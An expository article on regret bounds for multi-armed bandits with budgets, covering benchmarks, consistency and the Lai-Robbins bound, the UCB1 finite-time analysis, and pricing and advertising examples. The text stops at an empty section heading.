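# Regret bounds for online learning with an unknown reward model and a budget

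## The decision problem: unknown rewards, a limited budget and a benchmark

Online learning is the study of how to make a long series of decisions without knowing in advance how much reward each option brings. A doctor chooses among treatments for one patient after another, a website chooses which headline to show each visitor, and a shop quotes a price to each customer. Every choice brings some reward and some information, but the option that looks most rewarding can differ from the most informative one, since an option may look poor only because the learner has hardly tried it. The basic version is called the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of identical-looking slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with different payouts. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces it to a 1933 paper by Thompson and names medical trials as a major early motivation.

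In many online learning problems, the learner has a limited budget as well as limited time. A shop has limited stock, for example, and an advertiser has limited money. The learner must use some of this budget to find out which choices work. Theorists measure its performance by regret, which is how much less reward it earns than a benchmark policy chosen with full knowledge of how rewards depend on choices. A regret bound is an upper limit on this loss. Some bounds describe only what happens as the number of decisions grows without limit, while others hold for any given number. How useful either kind is for ten thousand decisions, say, depends on the details of the problem.

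### Rounds, arms and contexts

In each of T rounds, where T is called the horizon, the learner picks one of K actions, called arms, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Rewards are noisy, so the same arm can give 1 in one round and 0 in the next, and only its average over many plays is stable. The learner sees only the reward of the arm it picked. For example, a website that shows a visitor headline 7 can record whether she clicks on it, but not whether she would have clicked on headline 3. The learner therefore has to explore, which means playing arms whose average reward it does not yet know, and each such play may bring less reward than the apparently best arm would have.

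The learner often sees some information before it chooses, such as the visitor's location or device. This information is called the context. An arm that suits one context may do badly in another, so the learner wants a good policy, which is a rule that assigns an arm to each context. Five arms and ten contexts already allow 5¹⁰ policies, nearly ten million, which is too many to try each one often enough to rank them. The learner can instead estimate the reward model, the unknown function that gives the expected reward of each arm in each context. The estimator is the procedure that turns past observations into this estimate. Without contexts, it can simply average each arm's past rewards.

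*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) added budgets to this problem in a general form. Each play yields a reward and consumes between 0 and 1 unit of each of several resources, every one of which has a budget. The process stops in the first round in which total consumption of some resource exceeds its budget, and the reward of that last round does not count. Time is also a resource, and every play uses the same amount of it. A null arm yields no reward and consumes only time, so the learner can always skip a round. The name comes from the knapsack problem, in which one packs a bag of limited size with the most valuable set of items. Here the learner does not know an item's value or size in advance, and it observes the reward and consumption only of the arm it plays.

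Authors differ on the stopping rule. Slivkins, Sankararaman and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints*, mostly let the learner continue to round T and count overspending as a second measure of failure, alongside regret. This softer rule suits a department that can overdraw its budget, whereas a hard stop suits a prepaid account. A single budget B and a hard stop are enough for almost everything that follows.

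### Regret and how fast it grows

Let OPT be the expected total reward of the best policy open to an informed decision-maker, someone who knows the probability distributions of rewards and costs for every arm but cannot foresee the luck of particular rounds. Regret is then

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \text{OPT} - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t<\tau} r_t\Big],$$

where r_t is the reward in round t and τ is the round in which the process stops (T + 1 if the budget lasts). The expectation averages over the noise in the outcomes and over any random choices the learner makes. Badanidiyuru and colleagues take the largest value of this difference over all possible distributions, so their guarantees cover a learner who happens to face the hardest case.

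Most of the theory concerns how regret grows with the horizon. The table gives three growth rates, with the total loss first and the average loss per round in brackets.

| Regret | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.1 × T | 10 (0.1) | 1,000 (0.1) | 100,000 (0.1) |
| Square root, √T | 10 (0.1) | 100 (0.01) | 1,000 (0.001) |
| Logarithmic, ln T | 4.6 (0.046) | 9.2 (0.00092) | 13.8 (0.000014) |

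Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the horizon T, and the loss per round then tends to zero. With linear regret, the loss per round is the same over a million rounds as over a hundred. With square-root growth, a horizon a hundred times longer cuts the loss per round to a tenth, and with logarithmic growth the loss per round falls almost to zero. The table leaves out the constants in real bounds. A bound of 50√T grows at the same rate as √T, but at T = 10,000 it allows a loss of 5,000, half of what a learner could collect if every round paid the maximum.

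A budget can also make a regret bound in terms of T uninformative. Badanidiyuru and colleagues give the example of a seller with B items, each priced at 1 or less, whose revenue cannot exceed B however many customers arrive. With 100 items and a million customers, regret is at most 100, so even a seller who never sells anything meets a bound of √T = 1,000. Badanidiyuru and colleagues therefore look for regret that is small relative to OPT, and state their bounds in terms of OPT and B.

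### Why the target is a mixture of arms

Without a budget or contexts, the informed policy plays the arm with the highest expected reward in every round. With a budget, this policy can perform very badly. Suppose the horizon is T = 10,000 rounds and the budget is B = 2,500. Arm A has an expected reward of 0.8 and costs 1 per play. Arm B has an expected reward of 0.4 and costs 0.1 per play. The null arm has no reward or cost. Costs are fixed, but rewards are random (for example, arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise).

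Playing only arm A exhausts the budget after 2,500 rounds and earns 2,000. Playing only arm B lasts the whole horizon and earns 4,000, twice as much, although B's reward per play is half as large, and it leaves 1,500 of the budget unspent. Each round in which A replaces B uses 0.9 more of the budget and adds 0.4 to the expected reward, so the remaining budget covers about 1,667 replacements, which add about 667. The best plan is therefore to play A in one sixth of the rounds and B in the rest, which earns about 4,667.

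The best mixture of A and B depends on the budget. With a budget of 1,000 or less, the best plan is to play only B until the money is gone, because B returns 4 units of reward per unit of budget and A returns 0.8. With 10,000 or more, the budget covers A in every round and no longer matters. Between those figures, the best plan mixes the two. Liu, Jiang and Li (2022) say in *Non-stationary Bandits with Knapsacks* that when there is a single resource, one optimal decision is to play the arm with the largest ratio of expected reward to expected consumption, and that several resources in general call for a combination of arms. In the example, this ratio rule is right only while the money runs out before the rounds do, because once both are scarce, time is in effect a second resource. Slivkins and colleagues observe that two arms and one resource besides time are enough for a mixture to beat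 either arm alone.

The advantage can be much larger than the 17 percent here. Badanidiyuru and colleagues describe a problem with d arms and d resources in which each play earns 1 and arm i uses one unit of only resource i. Each resource has a budget of B. Playing a single arm until its resource runs out earns B, while playing the arms in turn earns dB if the horizon is long enough.

If T and the budget grow in proportion, a learner that discovers with certainty that B is the best single arm, and plays only B from then on, still falls short by T/15, so its regret is linear. To do better, it must estimate costs as well as rewards and judge each mixture by its total reward over the whole horizon. Trial plays also reduce that total. Five hundred trial plays of A use a fifth of the budget, while 500 of B use a fiftieth.

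### Three benchmarks

"What an informed policy would earn" can mean several things, and a regret figure is hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark it uses. The least demanding benchmark is the best fixed arm, worth 4,000 in the example. The best dynamic policy may change arms between rounds depending on the money and time remaining. Its expected reward is OPT, as defined above.

The fluid benchmark is the value of a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Write x_a for the share of rounds that go to arm a, r_a for its expected reward and c_a for its expected cost:

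$$\max_x \; T\sum_a x_a r_a \quad \text{subject to} \quad T\sum_a x_a c_a \le B, \quad \sum_a x_a = 1, \quad x_a \ge 0.$$

The program allows arms to have fractional shares of the rounds, assumes each play yields exactly its arm's average, and requires the budget to hold only on average. In the running example, the budget constraint reduces to x_A + 0.1x_B ≤ 0.25. The best solution gives the null arm no rounds and spends the whole budget, so x_A = 1/6 and x_B = 5/6, with a value of 4,666.67. There is always an optimal solution that uses at most as many arms as there are resources, counting time as a resource. With one budget, this means at most two arms, including the null arm.

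The fluid benchmark is the largest of the three. The best fixed arm cannot beat the best dynamic policy, since playing one arm throughout is itself a policy. For the comparison between the dynamic policy and the fluid value, Slivkins gives a short proof:

1. Take any policy that keeps within the budget, and let it play the null arm once it can no longer continue.
2. Let x_a be the expected share of rounds in which it plays arm a. Each play of a brings r_a on average, whatever happened before it, so the policy's expected total reward is T times the sum of x_a r_a.
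3. Spending never exceeds B in any run, so it does not exceed B on average either.
4. The shares x_a therefore satisfy the constraints of the linear program, and the program's maximum is at least the policy's reward.

In the running example, the last two benchmarks are nearly equal. Since the costs are fixed, an informed decision-maker can play A 1,666 times and B 8,334 times, spending 2,499.4 for an expected reward of 4,666.4. This is about a quarter of a unit below the fluid value, which assumes that A can be played a fractional number of times (1,666⅔). Choosing A with probability one sixth in every round, and B otherwise, does slightly worse. The number of plays of A then typically varies by about 37 in either direction, the budget runs out early in roughly half of all runs, and the expected reward is about 25 below the fluid value. If costs were random too, the dynamic policy would adjust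 to past spending, for example by playing A more often whenever spending had run below plan.

Theorists compare learners with the fluid benchmark, a reward that possibly no policy can reach, mainly because OPT is hard to compute. The best arm in a given round depends on how much of every resource is left, and Badanidiyuru and colleagues doubt that any efficient algorithm can compute the best dynamic policy, even when all the distributions are known. Even the expected reward of a fixed mixture is hard to calculate exactly, because it depends on the random moment at which the budget runs out. The linear program that defines the fluid benchmark is easy to solve. Its value is at least OPT, so any upper bound on regret against it also holds against the best dynamic policy. However, some of the measured regret may be a loss that no policy could have avoided, which matters for claims that regret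 grows very slowly. The program also gives the budget a shadow price, the extra reward that one more unit would bring.

The best fixed arm is a poor substitute for the fluid benchmark. In the running example, a learner that earns 4,200 has a regret of minus 200 against the best fixed arm but 467 against the fluid benchmark. *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (2018) notes that the best fixed arm and the best fixed mixture can differ by a factor of two in simple cases.

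The same construction works with contexts if policies replace arms. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks* (2015) measures regret against the best static policy, which ignores the history and has to meet the budget only in expectation, and proves that this policy's value is at least that of the best adaptive policy. Slivkins and colleagues also relax the constraints, defining OPT as the best value over all algorithms that satisfy them on average, so OPT equals the fluid value by construction.

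The static mixture is a good guide only if the environment doesn't change. Badanidiyuru and colleagues assume that each play of an arm is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. An example from Liu and colleagues shows that without this assumption, a single change can make regret linear in T. There is one real arm, which costs 1 per play, and the budget is T/2. The arm pays 1 in the first half of the horizon and either 1 + Δ or 1 − Δ in the second, and the learner doesn't know which in advance. If it plays the arm in at least T/4 early rounds, the reward may go up after it has spent budget it could have used later. If it plays less than that, the reward may go down after it has saved too much. Either way it can lose TΔ/4, which is 500 when T = 10,000 and Δ = 0.2. Better estimation doesn't help, because the early rounds contain no information about the later ones.

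### Pricing limited stock and placing advertisements

In the standard application, a seller has B identical items and T customers, and the arms are prices. Each customer has a private value for the item and buys if the price is no higher than that value. The seller then earns the price and has one less item in stock. Otherwise, the seller earns nothing and keeps the item. Slivkins notes that the feedback is slightly richer than in the basic problem, since a sale at one price reveals that any lower price would also have sold.

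Badanidiyuru and colleagues construct a case in which two prices together earn nearly twice as much as the best single price. For illustration, suppose a seller has 1,000 items and 10,000 customers, of whom one in a hundred values the item at 1 and the rest value it at 0.1. At a price of 0.1 the stock sells out for a revenue of 100. At a price of 1 only about 100 customers buy, so revenue is again 100 and 900 items are left unsold. Now let the seller quote 0.1 to a random 9 percent of customers and 1 to the rest. About 900 items sell at the low price and about 91 at the high one, for a revenue of roughly 180. The mixture earns more because it sells most of the stock at the low price while still charging 1 to most of the customers who would pay it. They also find a similar doubling when a buyer with a fixed budget offers prices to a stream of sellers, such as workers on a crowdsourcing site.

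In pay-per-click advertising, the learner is the platform. Each user is a round, each advertisement is an arm, and the platform knows what an advertiser pays per click but not how likely a click is. Each click earns the platform that fee, which comes out of the advertiser's budget. Suppose advertisement X earns 1 per click and 5 percent of users click on it, while Y earns 0.5 and 6 percent click. X is worth 0.05 per showing and Y 0.03. If X's advertiser has a budget of 100 and Y's has 300, then over 10,000 users, showing only X brings in 100 and showing only Y brings in 300. Showing X to a fifth of the users and Y to the rest brings in 340.

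The platform can earn more by using contexts. Suppose half of users are on a phone, and 10 percent of them click on X while nobody else does. By showing X only to phone users, the platform can use up X's budget in about 1,000 showings, leave 9,000 users for Y and take 370. But it has to learn these rates from the clicks. Estimating a click rate of 5 percent to a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 showings, nearly half of the 1,000 that would use up X's budget if the platform already knew whom to show it to.

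## What consistency and asymptotic optimality guarantee

Under the oldest guarantees for a learner with an unknown reward model, the reward lost to learning becomes negligible as the number of decisions grows without limit. The phrase "asymptotically optimal" is used for at least three such guarantees. The first concerns the average reward per round, and the second concerns the exact constant in front of ln T in the total regret. The third comes from the pricing of limited stock and concerns the share of a benchmark revenue that a seller earns as stock and demand grow together.

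### Average reward

In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) considered a player who chooses one of two coins for each toss and wins a dollar for every head, without knowing either coin's chance of heads. One rule is to keep the same coin after a head and switch after a tail. Robbins calculated that in the long run this rule can earn as much as 17.2 cents a toss less than always tossing the better coin. A player who picks a coin at random and keeps it can expect to earn up to 50 cents a toss less. More tosses don't reduce either loss per toss, because the switching rule uses only the latest result and the other rule uses none.

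Robbins then gave a rule whose loss per toss does go to zero. The player draws up two endless lists of rounds in advance, one for each coin, which thin out so that together they take up a vanishing share of all rounds. In a listed round the player tosses the coin whose list it is. In every other round the player tosses the coin with the higher average so far. Each coin gets infinitely many tosses, so by the law of large numbers both averages converge to the true chances. From some round on, the player picks the better coin in every unlisted round, and the listed rounds hardly affect the average. With r* for the expected reward of the best arm,

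$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]=r^*,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{\text{Regret}(T)}{T}\to 0.$$

This property, called consistency, is the weakest of the three guarantees, though a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Robbins (2024) describes it as asymptotically optimal.

James Hannan, a statistician, proved a counterpart in 1957 for problems without fixed probabilities. The rewards there depend on the moves of an opponent, who may follow any sequence at all, so no arm has an expected reward to estimate. The benchmark becomes the best single arm in hindsight, given the moves that the opponent made. Writing r_t(a) for what arm a would have earned in round t, and a_t for the arm the learner chose, a learner is Hannan consistent if, whatever the opponent does,

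$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\Big(\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t)\Big)\le 0.$$

Hannan's result was stronger than this limit. According to Gilliland's *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems*, the average shortfall of Hannan's procedures shrinks at the rate 1/√T, uniformly over the opponent's sequences. Hannan's learner sees the opponent's past moves and can work out what every arm would have earned, whereas a bandit learner sees only the reward of the arm it played. Hannan's learner can also choose any arm in any round, whatever it played before. A budget makes later options depend on earlier choices, and regret can then be linear, as the earlier example of an arm whose reward may rise or fall halfway through shows.

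### The constant in front of ln T

Consistency allows regret to grow like √T, or even like T/ln T. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, asked how slowly regret can grow. They pointed out that the best spacing for Robbins's lists depends on the unknown rewards and so can't be chosen in advance. A good learner therefore has to use the data to decide when to try an arm again.

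Their lower bound covers policies whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T, on every problem in a given class. Without some such condition no useful lower bound could hold, because a policy that always plays arm 1 has zero regret whenever arm 1 is best. (Many later authors call this stronger condition "consistency"; here the word keeps the weaker meaning.) For any policy that satisfies it,

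$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\text{Regret}(T)}{\ln T}\ \ge\ C=\sum_{a:\,r_a<r^*}\frac{r^*-r_a}{d(r_a,r^*)}.$$

Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one observation from arm a gives, on average, against the hypothesis that its expected reward is r*. For rewards of 0 or 1,

$$d(p,q)=p\,\big[\ln p-\ln q\big]+(1-p)\,\big[\ln(1-p)-\ln(1-q)\big],$$

and for normally distributed rewards with variance σ² it is (p − q)²/2σ².

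Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean*, give a short modern proof, which runs as follows:

1. Take a problem in which arm a is inferior, and change only that arm, raising its expected reward to slightly above r*.
2. In the original problem, a policy that meets the condition almost certainly plays a in fewer than half the rounds.
3. In the altered problem a is the best arm, so the same policy must play it nearly always. The probability that it plays a in fewer than half the rounds is then only a little larger than 1/T.
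4. The two problems differ only in arm a, so only plays of a provide evidence about which problem the policy faces. To behave so differently in the two cases, it needs evidence amounting to about ln T.
5. Each play of a supplies about d(r_a, r*), so the expected number of plays is at least about ln T / d(r_a, r*). Each costs r* − r_a.

Suppose one coin comes up heads half the time and the other 60 percent of the time. The divergence is 0.0204 and C is 4.9. At T = 10,000, the formula gives about 451 tosses of the worse coin and a regret of about 45.

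Lai and Robbins also constructed policies that reach this constant, and they call such policies asymptotically efficient. The leader at any time is the arm with the highest average among those played often enough. The policy takes the arms in turn and compares each with the leader. It plays the arm if the upper end of a confidence interval for that arm's mean is at least the leader's average, and otherwise it plays the leader. The intervals widen slowly over time, so the policy keeps returning to arms with low averages.

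The constant in a regret bound can matter as much as the logarithm. For two advertisements with click rates of 1 and 2 percent, the Lai–Robbins constant is 3.2. Kaufmann and Garivier also give a guarantee for a simpler index that uses only the fact that rewards lie between 0 and 1, with a constant of 50 in this example. Both guarantees are logarithmic, but the second is about sixteen times the first because the simpler index does not account for how little a click rate near zero varies from one showing to the next.

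### Stock and demand that grow together

In revenue management, the study of how to price things like airline seats and seasonal clothes, the limit is of another kind. Gallego and van Ryzin, in *Optimal Dynamic Pricing of Inventories with Stochastic Demand over Finite Horizons*, consider a firm that must sell a fixed stock by a deadline. One of their examples is a New York fashion company with a selling season of nine weeks and no chance to reorder. The firm knows the average demand at every price, but customers arrive at random, and the best policy changes the price continually. Gallego and van Ryzin bound its revenue from above by solving a version without randomness, which amounts to the fluid benchmark. They then prove that a single fixed price is asymptotically optimal as the expected volume of sales grows. If the stock and the demand at every price are both multiplied by n,

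$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\text{expected revenue of the policy at scale } n}{\text{fluid benchmark at scale } n}=1.$$

This limit allows the number of unsold items to grow while their share of the stock shrinks. Suppose a shop has 100 items and sets a price at which demand averages 100, with customers arriving independently of one another (a Poisson process). The shop has items left over in slow seasons and can't sell more than 100 in busy ones, so it sells about 96 on average. With 10,000 items and average demand of 10,000, it sells about 9,960. The unsold share falls from 4 percent to 0.4 percent, while the number of unsold items rises from 4 to 40.

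The firm in this result knows how demand depends on price, so its whole loss comes from chance. Besbes and Zeevi (2008), in *Dynamic Pricing Without Knowing the Demand Function*, removed that assumption. Their firm observes only its own sales, so it must learn about demand during the season, as its stock shrinks. Besbes and Zeevi (2010) extended the approach to several products that draw on common resources. They again compare revenue with that of the best policy that knows demand from the start, and study the loss as volume grows.

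If each customer counts as a round, T and B grow in proportion here, and so does the benchmark. A ratio that tends to one is then equivalent to consistency. This equivalence fails when stock grows more slowly than the number of customers, for example as B = √T. The earlier seller who never sells anything then counts as consistent, although the seller's share of the benchmark revenue is zero at every scale.

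### Cost constraints and the Lai–Robbins bound

*Optimal data driven resource allocation under multi-armed bandit observations* (Burnetas, Kanavetas and Katehakis, 2025) extends both consistency and the exact logarithmic constant to a learner with limited resources. The budget arrives at a constant rate. The learner may save what it doesn't spend, but its total spending by any round cannot exceed what has arrived. In the running example, where A earns 0.8 at a cost of 1 and B earns 0.4 at a cost of 0.1, a budget of 2,500 for 10,000 rounds becomes an allowance of 0.25 a round. The learner cannot start with A, but it can play B five times, save 0.75, and play A in the sixth round, which gives exactly the best mixture. The paper's policies work in blocks like this one, and each block as a whole satisfies the budget constraint.

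The benchmark is T times the value of the linear program for one round. To find out which arms the learner has to pay to rule out, Burnetas and colleagues use the program's prices. In the example, an extra unit of budget is worth λ = 0.444 and an extra round, with no extra budget, is worth η = 0.356. An arm belongs in the best mixture only if its expected reward covers what it uses at these prices, λc_a + η. For a single budget, their lower bound is

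$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\text{Regret}(T)}{\ln T}\ \ge\ \sum_a\frac{\lambda c_a+\eta-r_a}{d(r_a,\ \lambda c_a+\eta)},$$

where the sum covers the arms that are in no best mixture but would enter one if their expected reward were high enough.

If we add an arm C that earns 0.5 at a cost of 0.55, the best plan never uses it, even though its expected reward is higher than B's. Playing A and B equally often costs the same 0.55 a round and earns 0.6, so the learner has to establish that C earns less than 0.6. This is the earlier two-coin problem, with the same constant of 4.9 and about 451 plays of C at T = 10,000. Without the budget, the learner would only have to establish that C earns less than A's 0.8, which would take far fewer plays.

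Any policy that stays within the running allowance also stays within a total budget of 0.25T, so its regret guarantee also applies when the whole budget is available from the start. The lower bound does not necessarily apply in that case, because the learner can spend more in early rounds.

Luedtke, Kaufmann and Chambaz (2016), in *Asymptotically Optimal Algorithms for Budgeted Multiple Play Bandits*, let the learner play several arms in the same round, as a company might run several advertising campaigns in a week. The expected cost in each round must stay within a fixed budget. Since the budget is now the only limit on which arms can be played, a learner who knows the rewards ranks the arms by reward per unit of cost. It selects them in that order until the budget runs out, including the last one with whatever probability the remaining money allows. If ρ* is the ratio at which the money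 runs out, the lower bound has the same form as before, with ρ*c_a as the reward that arm a would have to reach.

To reach this bound, the learner must play the poor arms the right number of times and leave almost no budget unused. The number of rounds in which it skips each clearly good arm must also grow more slowly than ln T. Luedtke and colleagues prove that two algorithms, KL-UCB and Thompson sampling, meet these conditions. KL-UCB ranks arms by the highest expected reward that is still plausible under the divergence. Thompson sampling draws a random guess at each arm's expected reward from the learner's current beliefs and acts as if the guesses were true. However, Luedtke and colleagues say that their argument about the clearly good arms "seems to be fundamentally asymptotic" and does not easily yield constants for a finite sample.

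### A million wasted rounds

Missing constants of this kind can hide a loss of any size. Take any policy that is asymptotically optimal in one of the senses above, and build a wasteful version of it. The wasteful policy plays the worst arm for the first m = 1,000,000 rounds, throws away the data, and then starts the original policy. No round can cost more than 1, so

$$\text{Regret}_{\text{wasteful}}(T)\ \le\ m+\text{Regret}_{\text{original}}(T-m).$$

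Dividing by T makes the first term m/T, which tends to zero, so the wasteful policy is consistent if the original is. Dividing by ln T makes it m/ln T, which also tends to zero, so the wasteful policy has the same constant C as the original. By the same argument, the wasteful policy is Hannan consistent if the original is.

If the budget grows in proportion to T, the wasteful policy can play the null arm for m rounds and run the original policy in the remaining rounds with the same budget per round. In the running example, each wasted round adds at most 0.467 to the loss, which is the benchmark's average reward per round. The added loss is again constant in T, so its share of the benchmark tends to zero.

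This loss becomes small relative to T much sooner than it becomes small relative to C ln T. With coins whose success probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, tossing the worse one a million times adds 100,000 to the regret. After 100 million rounds, that is only 0.001 per round. After a billion rounds, it is still nearly a thousand times C ln T, which is about 101. C ln T reaches 100,000 only when T has nearly 9,000 digits.

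A policy can waste T/ln T rounds over a horizon of T and still be consistent. That is about 1,100 of the first 10,000 rounds and 72,000 of the first million. A policy keeps the Lai–Robbins constant only if its waste grows more slowly than ln T.

The construction is possible because of the order of the quantifiers in the definition of consistency. Consistency means that for every problem and every ε > 0 there is a time T₀ such that the regret per round is at most ε at every horizon T ≥ T₀. T₀ may therefore depend on the problem, and a learner that doesn't know which problem it faces cannot know T₀ either. A uniform guarantee reverses the order, so that one T₀ holds for every problem in the class, but it helps a learner with 10,000 rounds only if someone also shows that T₀ is less than 10,000.

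Robbins first asked which rule minimizes the largest loss per toss over all pairs of coins, for a fixed number of tosses n. He left that question open and turned to what he called "a much simpler problem", whether there is a rule whose loss per toss tends to zero for each pair as n grows.

His own solution shows how late T₀ can be. The conditions on the lists allow forced tosses of coin A in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, and of coin B in rounds 2, 20, 200 and so on. Suppose A's first toss is a head and B's first three forced tosses are all tails. B's average is then zero and A's is positive, so the rule plays A in every round except 2, 20 and 200 until B's next forced toss in round 2,000. If A has a 50 percent chance of heads and B has a 60 percent chance, this happens about 3 times in 100. Longer runs of tails are rarer, but each extra tail makes the mistake last ten times as long.

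Conversely, a policy that plays the best arm for a million rounds and the worst arm from then on is inconsistent. Good performance over the first million rounds therefore neither implies consistency nor follows from it.

### The limit as a guide to design

Many theorists nonetheless regard the limit as useful, because it can show that an algorithm explores in the wrong way. *The End of Optimism* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) gives the best example, using linear bandits. In a linear bandit, each arm is a known list of numbers, such as the features of a product, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of these numbers with unknown weights. Playing one arm can therefore provide information about another. The two dominant methods in practice are optimism, which plays the arm with the highest expected reward that is plausible given the data, and Thompson sampling.

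Suppose there are three arms, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.999, 0.002), and the true weights are (1, 0). The expected rewards are 1, 0 and 0.999. The third arm would be the best one if the second weight were above 0.5, so the learner has to rule out that possibility. Playing (0, 1) measures the second weight directly but adds 1 to the regret each time. Playing (0.999, 0.002) adds only 0.001, but the second weight affects its reward so little that noise hides the effect. By Lattimore and Szepesvári's formulas, the lowest possible regret is about 8 ln T. If the learner could not play (0, 1), the lowest possible regret would be 2,000 ln T.

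Optimism and Thompson sampling fail in such problems because they stop playing the informative arm too soon. To rule out (0, 1) as the best arm, a learner only has to establish that the second weight is below 1, and neither method then gives it a reason to play that arm again. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that, with a suitably placed third arm, the regret of optimistic algorithms with the usual confidence regions exceeds the best possible by an arbitrarily large factor. They argue that Thompson sampling fails in the same way. Worst-case analysis had hidden this because both methods are close to optimal on the hardest problems.

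Lattimore and Szepesvári call finite-time guarantees for each particular problem the "gold standard", and defend asymptotic analysis as a first step towards them that has often revealed the right trade-offs. There is some evidence for this in the case without linear structure, where the asymptotically optimal rules that Lai proposed in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* also did very well in simulations at moderate horizons.

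Lattimore and Szepesvári's own algorithm, a strategy they describe as "extraordinarily naive", is a less encouraging case. It begins with a warm-up whose length grows like √(ln T), slowly enough that it doesn't affect the limit. At both 10,000 and a million rounds, the warm-up plays each arm in a small starting set four times. With noise of standard deviation 1, an average of four plays has a standard error of 0.5, and the algorithm plans its further exploration from these estimates. If they later prove wrong, it discards all its data and starts again with a standard method.

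The horizon also matters in the three-arm example. A learner that plays (0.999, 0.002) in all of 10,000 rounds loses 10, while the exploration that is optimal in the limit would lose about 74. The loss from that exploration, 8 ln T, is smaller than the loss from never learning which of the two good arms is better only when T exceeds about 91,000 rounds. Optimism has a defect here, but correcting it would increase the loss at any horizon much shorter than that.

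Kaufmann and Garivier warn against a similar mistake with the Lai–Robbins bound. They agree that it is a good guide for designing algorithms, but describe a "wrong folk theorem" among practitioners, who believe that no strategy can have regret below C ln T at any time T, and that good strategies achieve this regret. Regret in experiments is often far below this curve. The bound concerns only the limit of the ratio of regret to ln T, and Kaufmann and Garivier say that it becomes relevant only once T is so large that any reasonable policy has almost certainly identified the best arm.

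The error is obvious with two coins whose chances of heads are 0.50 and 0.51. The constant C is 50, so C ln T is 460 at 10,000 tosses, but a player who tosses the worse coin every time loses only 100. C ln T stays above that player's loss until about 54,500 tosses.

Before the logarithmic phase, every strategy's regret grows linearly up to a time that depends on the problem. Kaufmann and Garivier note that with very many arms, this linear phase may be the only one observed. They also point out that several algorithms now reach the optimal constant but still perform quite differently in practice. To distinguish between these algorithms, a theory would have to describe the period after the linear phase, when estimation is possible but still difficult. Both researchers expect such a theory to be technically hard.

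## What a finite-time bound adds, and how one is derived

A finite-time bound is an inequality on regret that holds at every horizon T, with every constant stated. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) proves such a bound for a simple policy called UCB1, in the basic problem without contexts or a budget. The bound excludes the policy that wastes its first million rounds. With two coins that come up heads 50 and 60 percent of the time, UCB1's bound after a million rounds is about 1,100, while the wasteful policy has a regret of 100,000. The proof is short, and each term of the bound comes from a specific step.

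### The UCB1 bound

UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". The learner first plays each arm once. In every later round t, it computes an index for each arm and plays the arm with the highest one:

$$\text{index}_a=\hat r_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{s_a}}.$$

Here r̂_a is the average of arm a's past rewards and s_a is the number of times the learner has played it. The square root is the width of a confidence interval around the average. In round 10,000, the width is 0.21 for an arm with 400 plays and 0.11 for an arm with 1,600. An arm can therefore have a high index because its average reward is high or because the learner has rarely played it. While an arm goes unplayed, its width grows slowly with ln t, so the learner never stops playing any arm for good.

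Write Δ_a for the gap, the difference in expected reward between the best arm and arm a, and N_a(T) for the number of times the learner plays a in T rounds. Each play of a costs Δ_a on average, so

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_a \Delta_a\,\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)],$$

and it is enough to limit the number of plays of each inferior arm. Auer and colleagues do this as follows:

1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of s rewards between 0 and 1 is too high by w or more with probability at most e^(−2sw²), and the same holds for being too low. If w is the width in the index, this probability is t⁻⁴.
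2. Suppose the learner plays an inferior arm a in round t. Then a's index is at least as high as the best arm's. This can only happen if the best arm's average is too low by at least its width, or a's average is too high by at least its width, or a's width is more than half the gap. If none of these held, the best arm's index would be above r*, and a's index would be below it.
3. Once the learner has played a at least 8 ln T/Δ_a² times, a's width is at most half the gap. From then on, the learner plays a only when one of the two averages is misleading.
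4. Misleading averages are rare. The number of times the learner has played each arm by round t depends on chance, so the proof adds up the probabilities for all possible pairs of numbers. There are at most t² pairs, each with probability at most 2t⁻⁴, which gives 2/t² for round t. Added over all rounds, however many there are, this comes to at most π²/3, or about 3.3.

The expected number of plays of a is therefore at most 8 ln T/Δ_a² + 1 + π²/3, where the 1 comes from rounding up in step 3. Multiplying by the gap and adding over the inferior arms gives

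$$\text{Regret}(T)\ \le\ \sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_a}+\Big(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\Big)\sum_a\Delta_a .$$

The first sum is the regret from telling the arms apart. Halving an arm's gap quadruples the number of plays needed to detect it but halves the regret per play, so that arm's term doubles. The second sum is the regret caused by misleading averages, and it does not grow with T.

The 8 comes from using a simple proof and a wide confidence interval. In the limit, the Lai–Robbins constant requires at most ln T/(2Δ_a²) plays of an inferior arm, a sixteenth of UCB1's figure or less. Auer and colleagues also give a more complicated policy, UCB2, for which the 8 can be brought arbitrarily close to ½. As it approaches ½, however, another constant in the bound, which a purely asymptotic statement would omit, grows without limit.

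The bound holds even if the rewards of different arms depend on each other. The rewards of a single arm can also be dependent, as long as the arm's expected reward stays the same regardless of its past rewards. The learner must know the range of the rewards, because the width in the index is calculated for rewards between 0 and 1. *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) discusses rewards whose scale is unknown and whose extreme values are rare. No policy that performs well across that whole class can have logarithmic expected regret, although existing policies come arbitrarily close to it.

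### A bound that does not depend on the gaps

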